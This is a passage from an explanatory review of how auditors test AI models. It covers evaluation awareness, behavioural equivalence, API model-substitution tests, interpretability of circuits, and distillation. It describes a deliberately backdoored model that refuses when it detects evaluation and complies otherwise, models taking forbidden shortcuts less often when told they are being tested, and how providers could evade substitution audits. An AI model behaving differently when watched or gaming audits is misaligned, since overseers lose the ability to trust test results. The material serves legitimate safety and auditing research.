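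Another demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model with public weights. The training data contained each prompt twice, once after an instruction indicating evaluation and once after one indicating real use. After training on about 1,500 examples on a single graphics processor, the model learned to output the label REFUSE in the first case and COMPLY in the second. On new prompts with the original instructions, it chose the intended label every time.

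The switch stopped working when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. It produced neither label in two thirds of cases, and in the remaining 960 it produced REFUSE all but once. It had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the general idea of being evaluated. The demonstration shows that a model can pass a test perfectly and behave differently outside it, but it isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models, because this switch was trained in on purpose.

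The theorem rules out inferring good behaviour everywhere from good behaviour under one regime. An evaluator can avoid this limit by changing the regime or by observing more than behaviour, such as the model's activations. The theorem doesn't imply that behavioural tests are useless, that a model which passes them is deceiving anyone, or that benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

### Does evaluation awareness change behaviour?

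In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then looked for links between those readings and the model's actions. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

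Other experiments change what a model is told and compare the results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. These numbers come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it takes forbidden shortcuts by a factor of about five.

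Test awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. Auditors who check only whether a model knows it is being tested could therefore miss the cause of a distorted result.

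### Different answers elsewhere, or the same answers everywhere

Two models can agree on a test but answer differently on other inputs, as a clean model and a copy with a backdoor do. Better prompts can expose that difference. Two systems can also agree on every possible input and differ only in procedure, like linear and binary search on sorted lists, and someone who sees only their answers can't detect this with any prompt. Discussions of what tests miss often merge these two situations. The non-identifiability theorem is about models that behave differently outside the test, so it gives no reason to think that models which agree everywhere are dangerous.

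If two models have the same distribution of outputs for every input, neither can cause more harm through its outputs than the other when people use them in the same way. Harmful outputs include instructions for making a weapon, false medical advice and discriminatory decisions.

The argument extends to many side effects. Suppose the auditor compares every command that two agents' models write, as well as their final replies, and the models agree on all inputs. They will cause the same side effects with the same probabilities in the same software and environment, unless timing makes a difference. The bookkeeper missed the altered invoice because the final reply was only part of what system B's model had written.

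An auditor worried about harmful content has good reason to look at outputs first, because a hidden goal that never affected the output for any input would not cause any harmful content. Such a goal could still matter if someone retrained the model later, and models with identical outputs could differ in running cost and response time.

Nobody can test all inputs, so in practice this argument supports making tests broader and more realistic. The framework of the non-identifiability theorem includes a limit on how much realism leaves uncovered. Let *Z* be everything the model observes, and let *R* be the regime, which is either testing or use with equal probability. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. If *V* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's action probabilities in the two regimes, then

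*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*)),

with information measured in natural units. If *I* is 0.005, for example, *V* can't exceed 0.1. If the test is impossible to distinguish from use, *I* is zero and the model's actions have the same distribution in both. The auditor then has only the sampling problem left, and the limit of about 3/*n* applies.

The strongest evidence for this approach comes from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from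 four releases.

Researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), while the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). The model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use.

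The method predicted exact rates less well. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, it did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools whose results depend on outside conditions. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

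Outside auditors don't usually have access to a company's private conversations. To test whether public ones could serve instead, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Predictions based on the public conversations were weaker than those based on private data, but still informative. One risk is that people now use chatbots differently than they did in these older conversations.

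### Checking which model a service runs

Auditors and customers already test output equivalence on commercial services. Many companies sell access to a language model through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive replies. The customer can't see which model produces the replies. A provider might save money by running a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for secretly running a different model from the one advertised.

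When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run an authentic copy and compare it with the service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to each system and collects an average of ten replies per prompt from each. The auditor then measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

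Let *s*(*P*, *P*) be the average similarity between two replies from the authentic model, *s*(*Q*, *Q*) the average between two from the service, and *s*(*P*, *Q*) the average between one reply from each. The test uses the quantity

*D* = *s*(*P*, *P*) + *s*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 × *s*(*P*, *Q*).

Suppose the authentic model answers "red" or "blue" with equal probability, while the service always answers "red". Two authentic replies match half the time, two service replies always match, and an authentic reply matches a service reply half the time. *D* is therefore 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. If the service also gave each answer half the time, *D* would be zero.

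With a small sample, *D* is rarely exactly zero even if the systems are the same, so the auditor works out how large *D* gets by chance, either by comparing the authentic model with itself many times or by repeatedly shuffling the two sets of replies together. In the simulations, the test flagged a service if *D* was larger than 95% of these chance values.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At the simulations' 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag one or two of 31 honest endpoints by chance, so chance can't plausibly explain all 11. Some endpoints differed more from the authentic model than an entirely different model would have. A flag doesn't prove bad intent, though, because a software error or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern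 that marks text as machine-written) also changes the distribution.

The test can detect changes that have little to do with its prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. This is encouraging for output testing, since training on one subject detectably changed the model's output on an unrelated one.

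A clean result is weaker evidence than a flag. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in the median case it missed about 23% of altered models. Small changes in numerical precision were harder to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared replies character by character, as they had to for models that divide text into different tokens, the test detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

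This measure cannot detect some differences even with unlimited data. For example, the authentic model might answer "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, while the service answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. The two systems never give the same reply, but two randomly drawn replies match in one position on average, whether they come from the same system or different ones, so *D* = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A test that counts only identical replies would catch this difference, but it needs far more data when replies are long, because exact repeats are rare.

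A provider can also try to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that recognise benchmark questions and send them to the authentic model, or that substitute another model for only some requests. Partial substitution is harder to detect than full substitution because *D* depends on the square of the difference. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a random 10% of requests, the expected value of *D* falls to 1% of what it would be with full substitution.

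*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is harder for a provider to notice. It requires only one reply per prompt from the service, so the auditor can use many ordinary-looking prompts without repeating any. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 replies to each prompt locally with the authentic model. Each reply gets a score based on the ranks of its tokens, where rank 1 is the token to which the authentic model assigns the highest probability. The auditor then checks where the score of the service's reply falls among the authentic model's 100 scores.

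If the service runs the authentic model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over many prompts, about a tenth of its scores should be in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. A cheaper model might produce tokens to which the authentic model assigns low probability, so its scores would cluster at one end. The test checks whether the positions are more uneven than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues found that it detected quantization, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution better than earlier methods with the same number of queries.

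The test moves most of the computation from the service to the auditor, who has to run the authentic model locally about 100 times per prompt. It therefore only works for models with public weights. Zhu and colleagues had not tried it against a provider who knows exactly how it works and could use the authentic model for prompts likely to produce unusual scores. Because the test reduces each reply to a single score, it can't detect a substitute whose replies differ but have the same distribution of scores.

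Both tests concern the distribution of replies to the chosen prompts. A provider that matched the authentic model's distribution exactly would pass both, even if it used twice the electricity or kept copies of private prompts.

The system behind a name can also change after the audit. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that providers often update a model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware without changing its name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Because the name stayed the same, researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

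OpenAI's API returns a code with each reply that is meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to tie an audit to one configuration, including dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. A new code doesn't prove that the answers changed. To check whether they did, an auditor can use the two-sample test to compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones instead of with replies from an authentic copy. This also works for models whose weights are secret.

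## Do networks with the same answers run the same algorithm?

Linear search and binary search give the same answers on a sorted list, but reading their code shows that they work differently. A neural network has no such code to read, because its method emerges in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field have argued for years about whether networks that give the same answers use the same method, and much of the argument concerns one small task, modular addition.

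### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For a modulus *p*, a network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, both smaller than *p*, and must return the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*.

For their 2023 paper *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Some had ordinary attention, which controls how much each piece of the input contributes to the processing of the others. In the rest, every piece always contributed equally. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the two kinds used different algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza. Others had already described Clock.

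Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number that emerges in training. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so neighbouring numbers are *w* = 30° apart.

Clock adds the two angles. The network only has the coordinates of the points, so it multiplies them and combines the products:

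cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* × cos *wb* + cos *wa* × sin *wb*

This gives the point for *a* + *b*. Nothing special has to happen when the sum passes *p*, because the circle closes on itself. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score, known as a logit:

Clock score of *c* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less.

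Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding the slice of a pizza that holds a piece of pepperoni. It can do this approximately with absolute values, so it never has to multiply one input by the other. The scores are

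Pizza score of *c* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one comes first unless it is zero, but it does change the size of the lead. On a 12-hour clock with one circle, the formulas give these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock: right answer, next best | Pizza: right answer, next best |
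|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0, 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so Pizza has no way to distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

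Even when a Clock network and a Pizza network are both always right, an auditor may be able to tell them apart by their scores, because in Pizza the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs explains almost all the variation. The value was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network. An auditor with grey-box access to the scores could have made this measurement without the weights.

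They also varied the strength of attention gradually. Strong attention favoured Clock and weak attention favoured Pizza, apparently because attention gives the network a way to multiply. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all. Many researchers had hoped that similar networks trained on similar data would form similar circuits, an idea known as the universality hypothesis, but the 2023 results looked like a counterexample.

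### The case for a single algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

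In the approximate version, each clue is a group of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. Two circles in the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed have *k* = 17 and *k* = 3. On the first, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. On the second, they are 20 and 39. Suppose the neurons for the first circle narrow the answer down to 0 and its two nearest neighbours on each side, giving the group 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. If the neurons for the second circle do the same, they leave 19, 39, 0, 20 and 40, so only 0 is in both groups.

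McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of *p*. They also count the circles in trained networks with and without attention, for many values of *p*, and find the same slow growth. They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

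On this reply, the two calculations differ but share a more general description. "Combine several rough clues about the answer" covers both Clock and Pizza, while "multiply the coordinates" covers only Clock. A similar dispute concerns whether Euclid's subtraction and division methods are one algorithm. For an auditor, the right level of description depends on the claim. The general description explains why both networks can add correctly, but not why one of them has a much smaller lead for 10 + 3 than for 6 + 7. That difference would matter if someone used the scores as a measure of confidence.

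In a second paper from the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the networks labelled Clock don't use the Clock calculation. They examined the combined activations of all the neurons in the first layer after attention that belong to one circle. Under Clock, the activations for all pairs (*a*, *b*) should form a ring, with each pair at the angle of its sum, while under Pizza they should form a filled disc of midpoints. They found a disc in both kinds of network, including the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

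The published networks differ in how strongly their scores depend on *a* − *b*, so the disagreement is about what that difference means. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also define sameness broadly. When they trained a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them first, its activations formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. They count this as the same family of solutions because a disc is a flattened version of that surface. Even so, their results are a reason for caution about audits that rely on an explanation of how a model works. The Clock explanation was supported by several experiments and concerned one of the simplest tasks in the field, yet researchers with the same trained networks still rejected it.

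### Many explanations for one network

Researchers usually support an explanation of a network with causal tests, in which they change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

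One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same results but produce different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways for the method a network uses.

They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of the components in the network, which had six hidden neurons. They kept the 85 subsets that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations of the network in total.

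Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions. Suppose the proposed algorithm is "A or B, but not both", and certain neurons are supposed to hold the value of "A or B". The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where "A or B" is 1, and records those neurons' activations, then runs it on 0 and 0 with the recorded activations pasted in. According to the algorithm, the output should now be 1, because "A or B" is 1 and "both" is still 0. A match between algorithm and neurons is perfect if the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for every such swap. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

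The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone.

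These totals exaggerate the problem for an auditor, since they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But the XOR network also passed the tests for two different algorithms, and those explanations conflict about what it computes. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that this needn't matter if the explanations are useful for predicting or controlling the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An auditor could likewise accept several explanations of a model if they make the same predictions about the behaviour in question. If a developer shows that one explanation passes causal tests, the auditor should ask whether a rival explanation that predicts unsafe behaviour would pass too.

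Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar surplus of circuits in real language models but interpreted it more reassuringly. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their main task, the model saw a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and had to continue with D. The rule was always the same, but the words ranged from rare to common in the models' training data.

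An automated method extracted the circuits by removing connections that barely affected the output. In each of the five models, Makou and colleagues ran it three times for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits in total. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections found in at least one circuit appeared under all five conditions. From these differences alone, one might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

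To check this, they took the connections that the method had found for only one frequency range and added them to the core common to all the ranges. If these connections were specialised, they should mainly have helped with words from their own range. But the connections helped with words from other ranges 81% to 97% as much. A somewhat larger core of connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Two runs on the same frequency range also produced noticeably different circuits. The extraction method seems to return one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and small changes in the input affect which one.

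A test that finds no difference is only informative if it would have found a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still miss advantages in the copying task of up to about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also don't cover specialisation within a component.

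A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the extraction method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Two circuit diagrams that look different are weak evidence of two mechanisms. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is more informative.

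### Comparing two models without explaining either

Makou and colleagues compared circuits within one model at a time, but an auditor may want to compare two models, such as an approved model and its replacement. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition of equivalence that doesn't require finding the right explanation first. They define an interpretation as a description of the algorithm a network follows on a task, at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This resembles the definition of contextual equivalence, with all possible implementations in place of all possible surrounding programs.

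Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. To compare models M and N, their procedure does the following:

1. It makes a variant of M by altering components that play no part in the task, so the variant should still have M's interpretation.
2. It measures how well a linear transformation can convert M's activations into the variant's, and how well one can convert them into N's.
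3. It scores 1 if the variant is at least as close to M as N is, and 0 otherwise.
4. It repeats these steps with M and N swapped, and adds the two scores.

After *n* rounds with a total score of *s*, the models' congruity is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. If M and N share an interpretation, N is in effect another variant of M, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. *s*/*n* then averages 1, and congruity is close to 1. If the variants are always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0.

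Sun and Toneva tested congruity on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The measure can therefore indicate how much two networks' methods differ, as well as whether they differ.

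Sun and Toneva also measured congruity between language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva don't know why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

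The result depends on the chosen level of detail and on what limits are set on how researchers may match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. Without such limits, the definition becomes trivial, because networks with very different workings can all count as running the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 proof of this by Sutter and colleagues, which holds under mild assumptions. The procedure also requires white-box access and prior knowledge of which components matter for the task, so an auditor can't run it through an ordinary API.

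### Relabelling and model identity

Some internal differences have no consequences, such as the order of the neurons in a layer. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a network with even one ten-neuron layer can have millions of equivalents with different weight files.

Rotations can have a similar effect. Many parts of a transformer compare two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), the result is 1. Rotating both by 90° gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the result is still 1. If a network uses these lists only for such comparisons, rotating them all in the same way changes the lists without changing the network's answers.

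In *Position*, Glukhov (2026) uses these examples to argue that a model's identity is a convention. Behavioural tests can't show whether two models are the same, because they cover only finitely many inputs. Comparing internal structure doesn't resolve the question either, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires "identification and traceability of the AI system", according to Glukhov, and engineers routinely describe one model as an update of another.

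Glukhov wants regulators and engineers to state what they mean by "the same" when they compare models. Someone who relies on behaviour should specify the inputs and how much disagreement is acceptable. Someone who relies on structure should specify a "gauge fix", a rule for choosing one representative from all the equivalent sets of weights, or at least for deciding which differences to ignore. For example, sorting the neurons in each layer by the size of their weights would remove most differences in neuron order. Someone who relies on the training process still has to decide when two training runs count as producing the same model. Under such rules, a quantized model might be the same as the original for one purpose and different for another.

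The argument about structure is weaker for one common audit task, checking whether a company still has the model that was audited. If two copies of a model have identical weights and run on identical software, they compute the same function, apart from small variations in rounding. An auditor can therefore compare checksums, short codes that almost certainly differ if any part of the weight files differs. The reordered twins would fail this check even though they behave identically, but that only causes a false alarm. A checksum doesn't help decide whether last month's audit still applies to a retrained model, and Glukhov's demand for an explicit standard is reasonable in that case.

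Whether a change is mere relabelling can also depend on what is done to the model later. A rotation makes no difference while the arithmetic is exact, but quantization rounds the weights. Rounding (1, 0) to whole numbers leaves it unchanged. Rotated by 45°, it becomes about (0.71, 0.71), which rounds to (1, 1), a vector 41% longer than the original. Two models that gave the same answers before quantization could therefore give different ones afterwards.

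### Internal differences that predict behaviour

An internal difference matters more to an auditor if it leads to different answers on inputs that the test left out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a clear case of this. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data:

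- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Both rules accept (()) and reject (((. They disagree about ))((, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data and the ordinary test.

Every network scored at least 99% on the ordinary test. On the unusual strings, most networks fell into two groups that followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small third group accepted any string that starts with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used that shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut came from a circuit that formed early in training, which the networks later suppressed only on ordinary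 inputs.

A network's attention on ordinary strings often predicted its rule. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism consistently separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Networks with this pattern usually followed the nesting rule on the unusual strings. A similar method worked for 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions.

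The attention pattern predicted the nesting rule even in networks where it interfered with following that rule. Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns by making the network attend equally to everything before each position. Some networks became worse at following the rule, but those with the most common version of the pattern became better at it.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, internal features with a causal role gave the most reliable predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a language model's individual answers would be correct, in tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network would follow. Both results support examining a model's internals to predict how it will behave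 outside the test, but they don't provide a single method for choosing what to look for.

An auditor who thought of the string ))(( could have tested it without looking inside the network. White-box access helps most when nobody knows which unusual inputs to try. But Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks and knew in advance how the possible rules differed, whereas an auditor usually has one large model and no list of possible rules. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

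An ablation test on ordinary inputs can miss a component that determines what the model does on inputs the auditor never tried. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the unusual strings often changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

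## What does a model inherit when trained to copy another's answers?

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher's outputs. Companies use it to build smaller, cheaper versions of their models and to train new models on text from older ones. Students often reach similar answers by a different method than their teachers, and they can also pick up traits that nobody meant to copy. Auditors therefore can't assume that what they know about a teacher also applies to its student.

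### The distillation loss

A language model gives every possible next token a logit, or score, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the usual version for distillation:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. A higher temperature softens the probabilities, bringing them closer together. For example, three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at *T* = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at *T* = 2. Softening makes it easier for the student to learn how the teacher ranks the unlikely tokens.

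Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's probabilities *q*, averaged over the training data:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* × log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a student can match the teacher's top answer and still have a positive loss. For example, if a student gave the three tokens 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7% at *T* = 1, its top answer and the probability of that answer would match the teacher's, but the divergence would be 0.20.

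The training loss is an average, so a large disagreement on one prompt in 10,000 barely affects it, and prompts outside the training data don't affect it at all. It also has no term for activations or weights, so any internal method that produces the teacher's probabilities gives the same loss. Small errors can also build up over a long reply, and some students get stuck in loops that their teachers avoid.

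This version, called soft-label distillation, requires the teacher's probabilities. In hard-label distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict that text.

### GPT-2 and its distilled copy

Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with its student DistilGPT2. The teacher had 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student had 6 layers and 82 million weights. Each prompt listed four rising numbers among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and the model had to supply the next number.

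They searched for each model's circuit among its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's activations separately. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. To ablate a component, they replaced its activations with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept the component in the circuit if ablating it lowered the logit difference by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components in a similar way.

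Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Ablating the circuit itself made both models slightly favour the wrong number.

Both circuits had heads that detected the numbers, moved that information to the end of the prompt and computed the next number. The teacher had another head that earlier researchers had described as a detector of repeated items, although probes suggested that it mainly encoded the previous number. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in the student. The student also relied more heavily on the heads that remained:

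| Role of the head | Change in teacher's logit difference after ablation | Change in student's logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −27.8% | no such head |
| Detects numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Moves numbers to the end | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Computes the next number | −34.9% | −77.6% |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the student started from a logit difference of 3.75 and the teacher from 6.12. In absolute terms, ablating the head that moves numbers reduced the student's logit difference by about 2.7 and the teacher's by about 2.5. The student's still fell clearly more in the other two comparisons, by 3.3 against 2.0 and 2.9 against 2.1.

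Those starting values also mean that the two models' outputs differed. A logit difference of 6.12 makes the right number about 450 times as likely as the last number in the prompt, while 3.75 makes it about 43 times as likely. An auditor who sees only the top answer could miss this difference, but it would be visible in the probabilities. On another task, the models had to supply Mary's name at the end of a sentence in which John gives her something. On average, the teacher strongly favoured the right name and the student slightly favoured the wrong one.

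Some of the internal changes were harmless or even useful. One of the teacher's MLPs pushed it towards repeating the last number, and the student had no equivalent MLP. A single MLP in the student seemed to do what two MLPs did in the teacher.

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study on two other pairs. BERT is an older model that reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT is its student. The third pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student with 4 billion weights whose developers had removed half of the teacher's 32 layers before distillation. Ablating one component lowered performance on the number task by these average amounts:

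| Pair | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
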